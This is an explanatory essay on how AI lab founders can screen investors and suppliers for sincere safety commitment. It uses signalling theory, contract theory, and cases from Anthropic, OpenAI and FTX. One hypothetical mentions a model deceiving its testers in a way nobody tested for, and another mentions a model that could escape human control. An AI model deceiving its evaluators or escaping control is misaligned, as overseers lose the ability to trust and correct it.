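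Asking for more also runs into Rosenstock's limit, since a company may be unable to afford the signal and stay competitive. It may be easier to choose actions whose cost grows with the lab. A fixed donation becomes a weaker signal as labs become more valuable, but giving up a fifth of the profits on a stake costs three times as much when the stake is worth three times as much. If the costs in the example had tripled with the prize, to $180 million and $420 million, the action would still separate the types.

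Founders should also compare an old action with what the partner could hope to gain at the time. An investor who paid for safety research when hardly anyone expected labs to make money gave better evidence than one who spends the same amount now. But this evidence is old, and the investor may have changed since.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

A partner can signal commitment by taking on a cost at the outset, or by arranging to suffer one only if it breaks its promise. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, drew this distinction for governments in a crisis. He called the first kind of signal sinking costs, as when a government mobilises troops. He called the second tying hands, as when a president publicly vows to defend an ally and will face angry voters after backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying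 their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

Tied hands are attractive because an honest sender never has to pay. Suppose an investor deposits $150 million with a third party and will forfeit the money if it ever presses the lab to skip a safety test. A committed investor expects to get all of it back. An uncommitted investor who plans to break the promise must weigh the $100 million it would gain against the risk of losing the deposit. If the founder could prove a breach 80% of the time, the expected loss would be $120 million and the investor would not sign. At 60%, the expected loss would be $90 million and the investor would sign. A large penalty is therefore of little use when nobody can prove a breach, as with a promise to take safety seriously.

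An uncommitted investor might also sign and then keep the promise, because breaking it would cost too much. The deposit then secures the conduct the founder wanted without revealing the investor's type. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats tying hands as a means of commitment and sinking costs as a means of signalling. A founder who cares more about what a partner does than why may be satisfied with commitment, as long as the penalty remains in force and covers the decisions that matter.

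Many actions combine the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves a country's chances if war comes. In a model that includes both effects, leaders sometimes bluff. Similarly, an acquirer that hires a well-known safety team before buying a lab has already spent the recruiting fees and will face embarrassment if it later dissolves the team. The fees and the embarrassment may both be small compared with the value of the lab, so a founder can't rule out a bluff.

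Binding commitments can burden honest partners too. A rule against releasing any model before 90 days of testing could delay an urgent security fix. A sincere acquirer may refuse to sign such a rule because the company can't foresee every case.

### Installment and reducible costs

Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in timing and conditions. The sender incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, but incurs a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its promise. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) identifies the two other combinations of timing and conditions.

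The sender incurs installment costs later, whether or not it keeps its word. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. The sender incurs reducible costs up front but can recover some of their value by following through. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was a nuisance if peace held, but it would have reduced American losses in a war, which made the threat of war more believable.

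Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four kinds of cost to AI, including to companies releasing language models. The last column of the table below adds an action a founder might see from a partner.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example | A partner's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | An investor gives $50 million to independent safety researchers before the deal |
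| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Public commitments to test models | An acquirer publicly promises a lab's staff that safety tests will precede every launch, knowing that many would resign if it broke its word |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems | A compute supplier agrees to give outside safety researchers free chips every year for five years |
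| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its promise | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | An acquirer builds a secure testing site that pays for itself only if the lab uses it |

An action can be in this table without being informative. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs. Imposing them may show something about a government's intentions, but they bind every company it regulates, so a founder can't use compliance to tell two compliant companies apart. Testing facilities may also be uninformative, because a company may build them simply to avoid selling faulty products. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that businesses may think about these costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

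The compute supplier's promise of free chips has its own weakness, because the supplier can announce five years of chips, win the contract and stop after one. Quek suggests that a sender may need to tie its hands to make installments believable, which the supplier could do by agreeing to a penalty for each year it misses.

### Which costs people find convincing

Quek also tested how people respond to each kind of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults recruited online read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely Country X was to carry out its threat. The average ratings, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely), were as follows:

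| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more convincing only when Country X could recover it by following through. With the other three kinds of cost, low-cost threats were no more believable than free ones. One possible reason, which Fearon had suggested earlier, is that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender won't bear the cost of a full one. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs persuaded people. A high installment cost was not a statistically significant improvement over no cost, perhaps because people discount future payments.

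A founder could conclude from this that a partner's small gestures shouldn't count for much, but the experiment measured only whether participants believed a threat. The dispute was imaginary, so nobody could check whether Country X meant what it said. In earlier experiments, Quek found that senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers gave way just as often without that signal. A founder may therefore overlook an action that is informative.

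### Wealth and skill at looking good

In the example so far, committed partners differ from uncommitted ones only in how much they value safety. Real partners also differ in wealth, public-relations skill and willingness to mislead, and each of these can make a costly action easier. For a company with $100 billion in cash, a $140 million donation is a small expense. Suppose half of all uncommitted partners are rich enough to act as often as committed ones do, 80% of the time, while the other half still act 10% of the time. Uncommitted partners then act 45% of the time overall, and the chance that a partner who acts is committed falls from 77% to 43%.

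*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem. A sender's natural action is what it would do if it weren't trying to impress anyone, and its gaming ability is how easily it can do more than that. An observer who wants to learn the natural action sees only what the sender actually does, which reflects both. As the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

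A simplified form of the idea appears in slides by Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*:

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *x* is what the partner visibly spends on safety, *η* is what it would have spent anyway, and *γ* is its gaming ability. The weight *β* is how strongly the founder's decision responds to spending, and *m* grows with the stakes or the ease of manipulation. Suppose one investor would spend $50 million unprompted and has a gaming ability of 10, while another would spend $10 million unprompted and has a gaming ability of 40. If *mβ* is 1, they spend $60 million and $50 million, and the founder ranks them correctly. If *mβ* is 2, they spend $70 million and $90 million, and the founder wrongly ranks the second investor as more committed.

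A desire for a good image has a similar effect. Frankel and Kartik place a 2006 model by economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in the same family of models. In it, people do good deeds partly because they care about the cause, partly for material reward and partly to look good. When a deed becomes more visible, those who care most about their image do more of it, and observers find it harder to tell why anyone did it. A chief executive may sincerely want to be seen as responsible yet have no intention of giving up a product launch when nobody is watching.

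Founders can limit the damage by giving a well-known signal less weight than it seems to deserve. Suppose that natural spending and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and that *m* is 1. A founder who takes spending at face value (*β* = 1) then makes errors as large, on average, as one who ignores it. If the founder keeps adjusting the weight to fit what partners do, it settles at about 0.68. Committing in advance to a weight of about 0.59 reduces the average squared error by a further 9%, because partners game the signal less when they gain less from it. But once the partners have acted, their spending is more informative than that weight implies, so the founder will be tempted to break the commitment and rely on it more.

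Actions that few people see may also be better evidence. Frankel and Kartik found that showing an action to more observers can make it less informative to the existing ones, because whoever takes the action then has more to gain from inflating it. A donation that regulators, journalists and job applicants will all hear about is a good investment even for an uncommitted company. A founder may learn more from how the company handled an unpublicised safety problem in one of its own products, if the founder can find out.

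### Why sincere partners may not send the signal

Costly signals also fail when committed partners are unwilling to send them. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why this happens more often with promises of restraint than with threats. A signal is credible when it would be costly for a dishonest sender, even if it costs an honest one nothing. Governments that are willing to fight can often find such signals. A public threat, for example, costs them nothing because they intend to carry it out.

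A government trying to show it is peaceful usually has to give something up. If it cuts its army to reassure one neighbour, it becomes more vulnerable to the others, so peaceful governments may settle for small gestures, which hostile ones can easily copy. An AI investor has the same problem if it promises to accept long delays, because competing labs can use the time to get ahead. An investor that cares deeply about safety might believe that falling behind a reckless competitor would make the world more dangerous.

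Yoder adds that sincere governments may rely on others to provide shared benefits. A small country that wants open trade might keep its own tariffs high while a larger one maintains the trading system. Likewise, a committed investor may decline to fund safety research because a richer company already does. Leaders also find it harder to stake their reputations on promises of restraint, because the public tends to punish them more for concessions than for toughness. Shareholders may also be reluctant to punish a company for breaking a safety promise when the breach made them money.

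Founders should therefore be slower to draw conclusions from inaction. Suppose an action is so expensive that only 20% of committed partners and 2% of uncommitted ones take it. A partner who acts has an 81% chance of being committed, but one who doesn't still has a 26% chance, only slightly below the original 30%. A committed partner may also skip an expensive gesture because it expects the founder to recognise its commitment in other ways. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) describes a similar case, in which employers have some direct information about workers as well as seeing their education. Some able workers skip the education, and better-informed employers hire them anyway.

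A founder can also make it easier for committed partners to show their sincerity, without making it equally easy for everyone else. Two investors could each agree to accept delays only if the other does, so that neither gives its competitor an advantage. A founder could also favour reducible costs, such as the testing site, which a partner recovers by keeping its word.

The hardest case is a partner whose power is growing. Yoder argues that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because early hostility would provoke others to contain it. An acquirer that has fallen behind in AI is in a similar position before it buys a lab. It needs the founders' consent and will make concessions to get it, but that need largely disappears once the sale closes. Its good behaviour before the sale may therefore show only that it knew it needed their consent.

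Even a signal that correctly identifies a committed partner can't guarantee that the partner will stay committed, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. They expect costly signals that only convey information to address this problem less well than measures that change what a government can later gain or that remove an option altogether. For example, a donation by one chief executive doesn't restrain the next, but giving up the legal power to overrule the lab on safety would bind them both.

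## The view that deal terms should do the sorting

An investor that chooses how to show its commitment will naturally prefer gestures that look generous but require little sacrifice. Since every investment comes with terms, a founder can use them to set the test instead. The founder can write terms that suit a committed investor but would require a real sacrifice from an uncommitted one, and see who accepts. Even if both kinds of investor accept, the terms may still restrain them.

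### Offering a choice of shares

A lab could offer investors two kinds of shares, much as Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurers offer customers two policies. Say a block of ordinary voting shares is worth 100 to any investor. For the same price, the investor can instead buy restricted shares, which carry no votes and let the lab delay a release for safety reasons without asking anyone. Delays cost money, so the restricted shares return only 70. But a committed investor also values the lab's right to delay at 40, while an uncommitted one values it at 5, perhaps for the good publicity.

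| | Ordinary shares | Restricted shares | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed investor | 100 | 70 + 40 = 110 | Restricted |
| Uncommitted investor | 100 | 70 + 5 = 75 | Ordinary |

An investor who takes the restricted shares gives up 30 in returns. The right to delay is worth more than that to a committed investor and less to an uncommitted one, so only the committed investor takes the restricted shares. The founder doesn't have to set their return exactly, because the two types choose differently whenever it is between 60 and 95. Below 60, both prefer votes, and above 95, both take the restricted shares.

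The founder has to adjust the terms as the lab grows. If its prospects double, the ordinary shares are worth 200 and the restricted shares return 140. A committed investor who still values the right to delay at 40 gets only 180 from the restricted shares, so prefers the ordinary ones. To separate the types again, the founder would have to raise the return on the restricted shares to between 160 and 195, for instance by selling them more cheaply.

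A harder problem is that the founder must be willing to sell ordinary voting shares to anyone who picks them. Insurers don't mind selling to careless customers, since they can make money from them at the right price. A founder who wants only committed investors will be tempted to turn away anyone who asks for votes. Once investors expect that asking for votes means losing the deal, an uncommitted investor who wants in will take the restricted shares and claim to like them. One way to keep both options open is to sell some voting shares, but too few to decide anything important.

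### When every investor accepts

Founders often offer only restricted shares instead of giving investors a choice. An uncommitted investor then compares the 75 those shares would return with the best return available elsewhere. If that is 60, the investor accepts, as a committed investor would. The founder gains the right to delay but learns nothing about whether the investor is committed, and the chance of that in the running example stays at 30%.

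An investor's acceptance is evidence of commitment only when the investor has fairly good alternatives. If a deal is worth 75 to an uncommitted investor and 110 to a committed one, and the money would return 90 elsewhere, only the committed investor accepts. If it would return 120 elsewhere, the founder loses both. Investors in a famous lab that has more willing investors than it needs usually have few alternatives that look as good. The lab can therefore impose almost any terms, so it can infer very little from an investor's signature.

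A lab in that position may not care what its investors are like, provided the deal terms cover everything the investors could do to it. Terms rarely cover that much, especially if an investor also supplies the lab's chips.

### Who decides what the contract left out

Suppose a lab's founder and an investor agree that the lab may delay any "unsafe" release. Two years later, a model passes every test in the contract but deceives its testers in a way nobody thought to test for, and the investor wants to launch. The contract now matters much less than who has the power to interpret it or to act in situations it doesn't cover.

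Economists call such a contract incomplete. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treat ownership as the right to make every decision about an asset that the contract does not assign to someone else. Both papers focus mainly on how this right affects people's willingness to invest beforehand. For example, a lab's staff might be able to build a tool for detecting deception that would cost them 30 and be worth 50. If an acquirer will own the tool, the staff must bargain for a share of the benefit. An even split would give them 25, less than the tool costs them, so they don't build it. If they will own it themselves, they can keep the whole 50, so they build it.

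Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked who should have control when a founder has no money and cares about something besides profit. Their reasoning applies well to a safety-minded lab. Suppose an investor puts in 90 and receives everything the lab earns. An early launch would earn 150 and a later one 120, but the founder values the extra safety of waiting at 50. Waiting is therefore worth 170 to the two of them together, compared with 150 for launching early. An investor with control will still launch early, because the founder can't afford to make up the 30 the investor would lose by waiting. If the founder has control, the lab waits and the investor still makes a profit of 30 on the 90 invested.

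Founder control fails when it would return less than the investor needs. If the project cost 130, nobody would fund it on those terms. Aghion and Bolton showed that the best arrangement can then be to make control depend on events, as with a loan, where the borrower runs the business until it misses a payment. A lab and its investor could agree that the investor decides on ordinary products but that an independent body takes over once a model shows some dangerous ability. This works only if outsiders can verify the event, and dangerous abilities are harder to verify than missed payments.

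### FTX's shares without votes

In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, of which about $500 million came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, talked about the dangers of AI and gave large sums to people working on them. He would probably have passed both close questioning and a test of costly actions.

Dario Amodei later said that Bankman-Fried had seemed enthusiastic about AI and concerned about safety, but had shown enough red flags that Amodei gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board. Amodei said Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out far worse than he had imagined. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Much of the money he had been giving away and investing belonged to FTX's customers, so his generosity had cost him less than it appeared to.

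Bankman-Fried accepted the restricted shares, as almost any investor who expected Anthropic to grow would have done, so the terms did not expose him as untrustworthy. They did make Amodei's uncertainty about him less dangerous. After FTX collapsed, the stake passed to managers whose duty was to recover money for FTX's creditors. In 2024 they sold it, by then about 8% of Anthropic, for roughly $1.3 billion. However well Amodei understood Bankman-Fried's character, he could not have predicted from it how those managers would vote. A stake of that size could not have controlled the company anyway, so keeping Bankman-Fried off the board may have mattered more than withholding his votes.

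Amodei's account also shows how judging people and setting terms can work together. Anthropic had few other sources of money on the scale of $500 million. Amodei didn't have to decide whether the red flags justified refusing it, because doubts too weak to justify rejecting an investor can still justify restricting one.

### Capped stakes and conditional money

Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and owns a competing lab, so its influence over Anthropic could cause trouble even if Google were sincere about safety. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google held about 14% of Anthropic in June and that a contract capped its stake at 15%. Amazon has agreed to a cap of 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), a review of the contracts Anthropic published with its stock-market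 filing. Both companies hold non-voting shares.

A cap prevents an investor from gradually buying control, but accepting one is probably weak evidence that the investor cares about safety. Nolan put the value of Google's stake at roughly $135 billion, and an investor with no interest in safety would gladly accept a cap and no votes for a stake worth that much. A large technology company may even prefer to have no votes, since competition authorities are more likely to object to a stake that brings influence over a rival.

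Google could still gain influence through the conditions on its money. Of the $40 billion it promised in April, $30 billion depends on Anthropic reaching milestones. Rijo found that Google can tie this money to revenue targets, though Anthropic blacked out the figures. If a long safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding without Google voting or commenting. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips. The interest rate on these notes is also conditional, at 9% for those issued in normal conditions and 13% for those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period."

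A founder who has bargained hard over votes should therefore check what a safety delay would do to every payment in the contract. A simple remedy could be a clause that extends each revenue deadline by the length of any delay an independent tester recommends.

### OpenAI's profit cap and AGI clause

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. The company capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI wanted to prevent a handful of investors from owning most of the gains if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

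How well the cap screens out greedy investors depends on how likely they think a very large return is. For an investor who sees a 1% chance of a 1,000-fold return, the cap removes 900 times the investment from that outcome, an expected cost of nine times the investment. For one who puts the chance at one in 100,000, the expected cost is less than 1% of the investment. The cap therefore cost least for investors who thought AGI was a fantasy. It may have discouraged some greedy believers, but it did little to distinguish committed investors from sceptical ones.

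Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, also accepted a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved it. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, the transfer of rights depended on an event. This restriction kept the most powerful systems from a commercial partner, and it too was easy to accept for a company that thought AGI was far off.

The event was hard to define. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. An accountant can check a profit figure, while the companies could easily end up in court over whether a system can "outperform humans at most work". But profit is a poor measure of danger, so the new definition made the term work more like a repayment schedule than a safeguard.

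Both terms lost most of their force once they became expensive. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised, replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares and gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%. Under the new deal, an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. A further revision in April 2026 made OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

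OpenAI had agreed to these changes partly because it needed more money. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had promised up to $40 billion in 2025 but could halve the sum if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. The cap protected the public from investors' greed, but the public took no part when OpenAI and its investors renegotiated. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did review the result. A term lasts only as long as whoever can waive it has an interest in keeping it, so before relying on one, a founder or funder should ask who can waive it and what they would gain by doing so.

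### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

Anthropic tried to give the deciding power to people who would gain nothing from giving it up. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's five members hold a special class of stock created when the company closed a funding round in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains the reasoning. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may pursue its mission as well as profit. But directors chosen entirely by profit-seeking shareholders might never use that freedom, so the trust elects some of the directors, and the number it elects rose over time to a majority.

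The company's stock-market filing adds protection for the founders. Its chief executive owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the other six founders have similar stakes. Ordinary shares would leave them with little say after the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained when some of them end or change:

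| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes | Not convertible |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No | Holder loses it on joining a competitor |
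| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No | Fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days |
| T | The trust | Elects most of the board | No | No expiry date |

The Class N voting restriction applies to the partner rather than the share, so Google cannot vote its stake, but someone who buys it from Google can. This hardly matters while the founders' share exists, because Class A can never outvote it. It will matter more when votes on the directors the trust doesn't choose pass to Class A holders.

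Buying Class A stock shows nothing about a person's concern for safety, since anyone who expects the price to rise will want it. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. Their response also revealed little about their concern for safety, because refusing could have delayed a listing that was about to make them a lot of money.

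The trust's power is also less direct than its majority suggests. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives decide when to release a model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and someone who teaches physics at Harvard.

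Trustees must also use the power they have. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the board's seven seats in early October. The trust was entitled to fill four, but it had not replaced a director who resigned in May, so it had been without a majority for about five months. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could generally break a tie.

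### Who can remove the trust

Soon after Anthropic announced the trust, critics asked whether shareholders could abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a large enough majority of shareholders could apparently overrule or change it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the thresholds. If the required majority were low, a few big investors might reach it together.

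Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated check of an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, found two ways to change the trust. From November 2025, one required 85% of the voting power, while the other depended partly on 75% of the founders' voting stock. Under the first, any group with more than 15% of the votes can block a change, and partners with non-voting shares can't help pass one. If the check is accurate, the founders were a greater threat to the trust than Google or Amazon.

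According to loops, by October 2026 converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic published the agreement later that month, along with its filing. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, so these are the two groups that matter. Popular AI says the employees' Class E shares give them a vote on specified protections, which is probably how they could help the founders.

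The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors better than from its own people. An investor who turns against safety can't remove the trust, but the founders and most of the staff together could if they came to see the trustees as an obstacle. Employees are a check on the founders, but they tend to own shares and may side with a popular chief executive, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did against its board in 2023. The trust offers some reassurance to a funder who worries that Anthropic's leaders will drift from the mission, but more to one who worries about an investor such as Amazon.

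Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. The Reuters story *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL, 2026) reported that once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. If someone uncommitted to the mission obtained the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. That duty is a weak substitute for the trust because it requires directors to balance profit against the mission but lets them decide how.

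### Whether strict terms drive good partners away

A committed investor may refuse strict terms for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. A pension fund may have rules against buying shares without votes, and a supplier with $40 billion at risk may want a director who can warn it of trouble. In the share example, a committed investor who values the restricted shares at 110 will still leave if another lab offers something worth 115.

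Stock market evidence suggests that most investors tolerate a loss of votes if the company is attractive enough. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the US had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Strong companies can demand such terms more easily, so founder control may not have caused the better returns. The figures also don't cover a young lab with one interested investor, which may have to offer a lower price or accept weaker terms.

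Asking for protection can also reveal bad news about the person asking, and Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling*, showed that people may leave a useful clause out of a contract for this reason. An investor who hears a founder insist on the right to delay releases may conclude that the founder expects long delays, and offer less. The lower offer is some loss to the founder, but the request does little harm to the relationship, since a committed investor ought to know about the delays and one who withdraws on learning of them was probably a poor match.

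Offence is easier to avoid. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, people resented control when another person chose to impose it on them. A founder who gives every business partner the same non-voting shares, and says so at the first meeting, isn't accusing any of them. But uniform terms give partners no choice, so the founder can't learn about them from what they choose.

A more serious drawback of taking votes away from investors is that the committed ones lose theirs too. If a lab's leaders abandon safety, an investor who would have objected can only sell. Directors appointed to guard a mission can also harm the people who paid for the company if they answer to nobody. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left it with an independent board to protect its social mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the board's political stands later led seven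 US states to sell almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, told the magazine that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and were difficult to remove.

Founders could let investors vote only on changes that weaken a safety rule. A committed investor could then help stop the founders from dropping a safeguard, without the arrangement letting an uncommitted investor speed up a release.

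## The view that trust should be extended in stages and checked

A founder has to write deal terms before seeing how the partner behaves under pressure. Supporters of a staged approach would begin with a small deal, watch what the partner does, and commit more only if it keeps its promises. A lab might rent a few thousand chips from a supplier before moving its main training runs there. A funder might pay for one research project at a lab before buying a stake in that lab.

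A kept promise is evidence that the partner was sincere and that someone at the company had the authority to carry it out. Repeated checks can also reveal whether the partner's commitment weakens over time. But an uncommitted partner may behave well because it knows the founder is watching.

### Good behaviour that lasts until betrayal pays

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. In one version, an informant who may be a friend or an enemy sends reports over many periods, and the stakes vary randomly from one period to the next. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy gains from a lie that is believed, but the lie reveals that the informant is an enemy. An enemy therefore does best to report accurately while the stakes are low, and to lie once a lie is worth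 more than continued trust.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) uses a five-period example to show how little a good record can reveal. In each period a board hires either a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, or an ambitious one, who is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he doesn't. The ambitious candidate has a one-in-three chance of sharing the board's aims. If he doesn't share them, he gets 3 from holding the job and following his own policy, 2 from holding it and following the board's, and at most 1 without the job.

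For a single period, the board would hire the safe candidate. Over five periods, there is an equilibrium in which it hires the ambitious candidate for the first four. He follows the board's policy for the first three periods whatever his aims are, so after three perfect periods the board still puts the chance that he shares its aims at one in three. In the fourth period, a candidate with other aims betrays the board half the time, so if he behaves well, the board raises its estimate to one in two. If the board hires him for the fifth period, he pursues his own aims.

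The board still gains, since it gets three good periods from a candidate it would otherwise have rejected. A founder who needs only a few years of decent conduct from a supplier might accept the same bargain. It is much less attractive to a founder who worries mainly about the last decision, such as whether to release a model that could escape human control. Patell and Guest make a related point about countries, which usually hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings. That works only if the other side will have later chances to respond.

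### How fast the stakes can rise

Suppose a compute supplier has promised to keep some chips free for a lab's safety research, but could secretly sell their use to another customer. The lab would eventually find out and end the relationship, so the supplier can do this only once. It values a dollar at the next stage at 90 cents today. Ignoring what it earns by cooperating, it betrays the lab now only if

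gain from betrayal now > 0.9 × gain from betrayal at the next stage

If an uncommitted supplier would gain $10 million by betraying the lab now and $100 million by doing so at the next stage, waiting is worth $90 million (0.9 × $100 million), so it waits. Committed and uncommitted suppliers then both have clean records after the first stage, and the chance that this one is committed stays at the running example's 30%. If the gain at the next stage is only $11 million, waiting is worth $9.9 million, so an uncommitted supplier betrays the lab now. The lab loses little and learns that the supplier is uncommitted. An uncommitted supplier waits only if the gain from betrayal grows by more than about 11% per stage (1/0.9).

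Not every supplier will calculate so exactly. Suppose that slow growth leads 80% of uncommitted suppliers to cheat at the first stage, and that 2% of committed suppliers appear to cheat because of accidents. A clean record at that stage then raises the probability that a supplier is committed from 30% to 68%.

The economist Joel Watson analysed relationships in which two partners, each unsure of the other, start small and raise the stakes over time. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, and they can quickly be told apart from untrustworthy ones. If the partners can revise their plans along the way, only the slower build-up examined in *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) survives.

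If a founder expected every bad partner to cheat at the first stage, a founder whose partner didn't cheat would want to renegotiate, skipping the remaining small stages and going straight to full stakes. A bad partner who foresaw this would behave well at the first stage and cheat later. Raising the stakes slowly therefore works best if the founder is bound to follow the schedule even after becoming convinced that the partner is honest.

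Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, added the income that a partner earns by continuing to cooperate. Let *x* be the partner's gain from betrayal, measured as a multiple of one period's income from cooperation at the same stakes, and let *δ* be the value today of a dollar next period. The fastest growth at which the partner will still betray now rather than next period is given by

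next stakes / current stakes = (1 − 1/*x*) / *δ*

In the numerical illustration, *δ* is about 0.905 and the bad types have values of *x* from about 11.5 to 30. The stakes can grow by up to 6.8% per period if the founder wants to expose the most tempted partner, but by only 0.9% to expose the least tempted. Less tempted partners are harder to expose because the gains from honest business are nearly enough to keep them honest.

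Hua and Watson also found that exposing bad partners early isn't always best for the side extending trust. If betrayal harms the trusting side more than it could benefit even the most tempted partner, that side prefers all bad partners to betray in the first period. If betrayal harms the trusting side less than it would benefit the least tempted bad partner, that side prefers them to wait, because it benefits from their cooperation in the meantime. A founder who fears catastrophic harm is probably in the first situation.

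### Whether AI deals can grow that slowly

If a partner values a gain a year from now at 0.9 times the same gain today, stakes that grow just slowly enough to expose the partner take about 22 years to rise tenfold. More frequent stages don't help, because the discount factor for a three-month wait is about 0.974, so the stakes can grow by no more than 2.7% a quarter.

AI deals grow far faster. The monthly price in Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX more than doubled within months. In April, Google promised Anthropic $40 billion, nearly 70 times Anthropic's whole funding round in 2022. A partner that expects growth like this has a strong incentive to behave well in the early stages, so its good conduct then is weak evidence that it is trustworthy.

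The stakes can rise faster if the partner doubts that there will be a next stage. Suppose it thinks the relationship has an even chance of surviving the year. A gain next year is then worth only 0.45 times as much to it as the same gain today, so the stakes can more than double each year, rising tenfold in about three years, and still expose it. A founder can create such doubt honestly by using several suppliers and promising none of them a renewal. But a partner that expects less from the future also has less reason to cooperate. In Hua and Watson's model, a partner will cooperate indefinitely at constant stakes if its gain from betrayal is below 1/(1 − *δ*) periods' income. That threshold is 10 periods' income when *δ* is 0.9, but only 1.8 when *δ* is 0.45.

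It is better to let a partner's investment grow faster than its power. How far the partner can be trusted depends on what it could gain by betrayal, which need not rise with the size of the investment. An investor with non-voting shares and a capped stake can put in ten times as much money without gaining ten times as much influence over releases. By limiting the gain from betrayal, restrictive terms can make an investor's past conduct a better guide to its future conduct, even when every investor would have accepted those terms.

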